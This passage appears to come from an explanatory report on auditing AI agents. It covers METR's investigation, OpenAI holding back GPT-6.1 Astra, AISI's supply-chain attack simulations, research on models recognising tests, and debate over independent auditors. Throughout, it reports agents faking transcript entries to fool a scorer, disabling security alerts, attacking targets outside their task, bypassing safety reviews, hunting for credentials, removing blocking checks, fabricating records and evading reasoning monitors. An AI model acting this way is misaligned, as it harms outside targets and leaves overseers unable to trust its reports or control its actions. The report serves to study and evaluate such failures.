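The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not included the check they expected, and METR thinks the answers they already had would have passed. Someone who knew in advance that these agents would do anything for a passing score, and who knew how the scorer worked, would have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop. To predict the attack, that person would also have needed to know about the agents' mistake, just as an auditor of KataGo needed to know that it misjudged rings.

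Another problem with this evidence is that some of the agents had tried to falsify it. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked entries. The fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR can't rule out larger fakes that it missed. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their chains of thought, which METR suspects is because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

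Investigators may not be able to rely on models' reasoning for long. OpenAI has since found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests where OpenAI had told them to.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had more text than it could read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It classified transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the tests under investigation. The classifier missed tampering by the agent that had started the message board. The team could not question the main model, and it had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

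The investigation therefore gives fairly good evidence of what these agents were trying to do that week, but it does not support a forecast of how often other agents would do the same. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, suggests that even specialists had not expected behaviour on this scale.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the kind of work it had done.

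This is a claim about a tendency and, in effect, its rough rate, since OpenAI judged that the model overstepped its instructions unacceptably often. OpenAI didn't have to predict which instruction the model would break next, or for whom, or know what the model was trying to do.

That last question can be hard to answer, as another case at OpenAI shows. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that an agent working inside the company switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had taken the instruction to cover the alerts too, and may simply have been too literal. How often such things happen matters most when deciding whether to release a model, but the people who have to fix it need to know why they happen.

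Holding a model back requires less evidence than releasing it, because a few dozen bad transcripts may be enough to show that it oversteps too often, but showing that it rarely oversteps would take a very large number of clean ones.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tested the GPT-6.2 models for whether agents bypass explicit refusals and whether models conceal obstacles that kept them from finishing a task. These behaviours are close to its two complaints about GPT-6.1. It also tested whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, as they had on the message board. Such tests can show whether a known fault has returned, but can't reveal one that nobody has seen yet.

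### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI had its own incident in July. Its *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software to reach the people who use it.

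AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, before OpenAI released it, to see whether it would do something similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

If the models had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With 48 runs each, Astra's true rate in this simulation could be from about 18% to 43%, and GPT-5.5's could be as high as 6%. Astra's true rate would still very probably be higher than Sol's.

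Some of the attacks may have been due to unclear instructions. When AISI reworded the task to limit it more clearly to a list of local systems, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. Astra also often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. It is hard to say whether this reflects well or badly on Astra. Asking permission seems more respectful of limits, but treating an automatic message as consent suggests that the answer had little effect on whether Astra went ahead.

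The 29.2% rate is for one kind of simulated task, which differed from real use in several ways. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and most users never give a model a task that offers an opportunity for this kind of attack. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI said only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

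A different set of tasks even reversed the ranking of the two models. OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* give some of the results:

| Simulation | Behaviour | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
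| AISI, cyber tasks | Completed an unsanctioned attack | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI, coding tasks | Serious misalignment flags | 34 | 73 |
| OpenAI, coding tasks | Tried to get around an automatic safety review | Never | 5% |

Both sets of results can be correct. If one coding task in 10,000 had resembled AISI's, Astra's high rate on those tasks would have added only one or two flags to its total, too few to affect the comparison. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to a buyer who wants help with ordinary coding, and AISI's are more relevant to someone who plans to run Astra on security work without the usual safeguards. Even in ordinary coding, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

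None of these figures measures how well a model could carry out an attack it had been told to make, which AISI tests separately. A model that scores perfectly on assigned attacks may still never attack uninvited. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest simulated network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

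AISI could run its test of Astra because a similar attack had already happened. It concluded that past incidents are valuable for assessing models, but that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown. It called how to spot such failures an urgent and open technical question.

### Models that recognise tests

Ofria's digital organisms passed his test by replicating slowly on the test inputs. A language model can also behave differently under test, because it can infer from small oddities that the situation is artificial. According to OpenAI, more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A newer model may therefore detect a test that an older one took to be real.

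Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings that they come across while working as agents, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real Codex use. According to Infobae, the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

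All six models did worse when they recognised a test, though most people would expect them to behave better. Their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use.

The likely explanation is that the models often guessed wrongly what the test was about. When they correctly identified the aim in their reasoning, they respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, they respected it 22.8% of the time. They may have ignored the warning because they took it for a planted instruction.

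Models that guess correctly might differ from the others in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct aim raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong aim lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose affect behaviour in it, but weaker evidence that they account for the whole gap, since the test cases and the real ones were only roughly matched.

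Written mentions also undercount how often models recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. But models mistakenly mentioned being tested in up to 23.5% of the real cases.

It can be dangerous for a model to mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. An auditor who sees a model attack a company it believes is simulated can't tell whether it would attack one it knew to be real.

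OpenAI reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models, even though it gave the wrong rate for each.

Developers have responded by replaying real past conversations, as OpenAI did with its Codex tasks, which leaves fewer invented details for a model to notice. But OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies can still reveal that the model is being tested. As models get better at noticing these inconsistencies, each realistic test will take more work.

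### Who should audit

A developer auditing its own models has access that outsiders usually lack, and ample computing power. OpenAI gives AI agents a large computing budget to search its models for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user.

After the four incidents, Anthropic did its own search of past transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the search is reliable, since a method that finds only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than others. In addition, a Claude model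 was reviewing the work of other Claude models, an arrangement that the review of Opus 4.8's card criticised.

Critics object that developers overstate what their own results show. *GPT-6 Astra*, a forum commentary on that model's system card, finds several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment unjustified. The 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), made six days after publication, acknowledged that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

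The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to describe what happened and also find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The Institute for Security and Technology puts more emphasis on timing, and argues that the main effort should move from tests before release to staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

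OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. METR said that no redactions removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from those it noted, and it praised OpenAI for sharing more data than first planned. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits that it valued at about $400,000. A commenter on the forum copy of the report blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wants neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US board that investigates air crashes, and wants legislation to compel companies that refuse.

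METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in after the next incident. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions.
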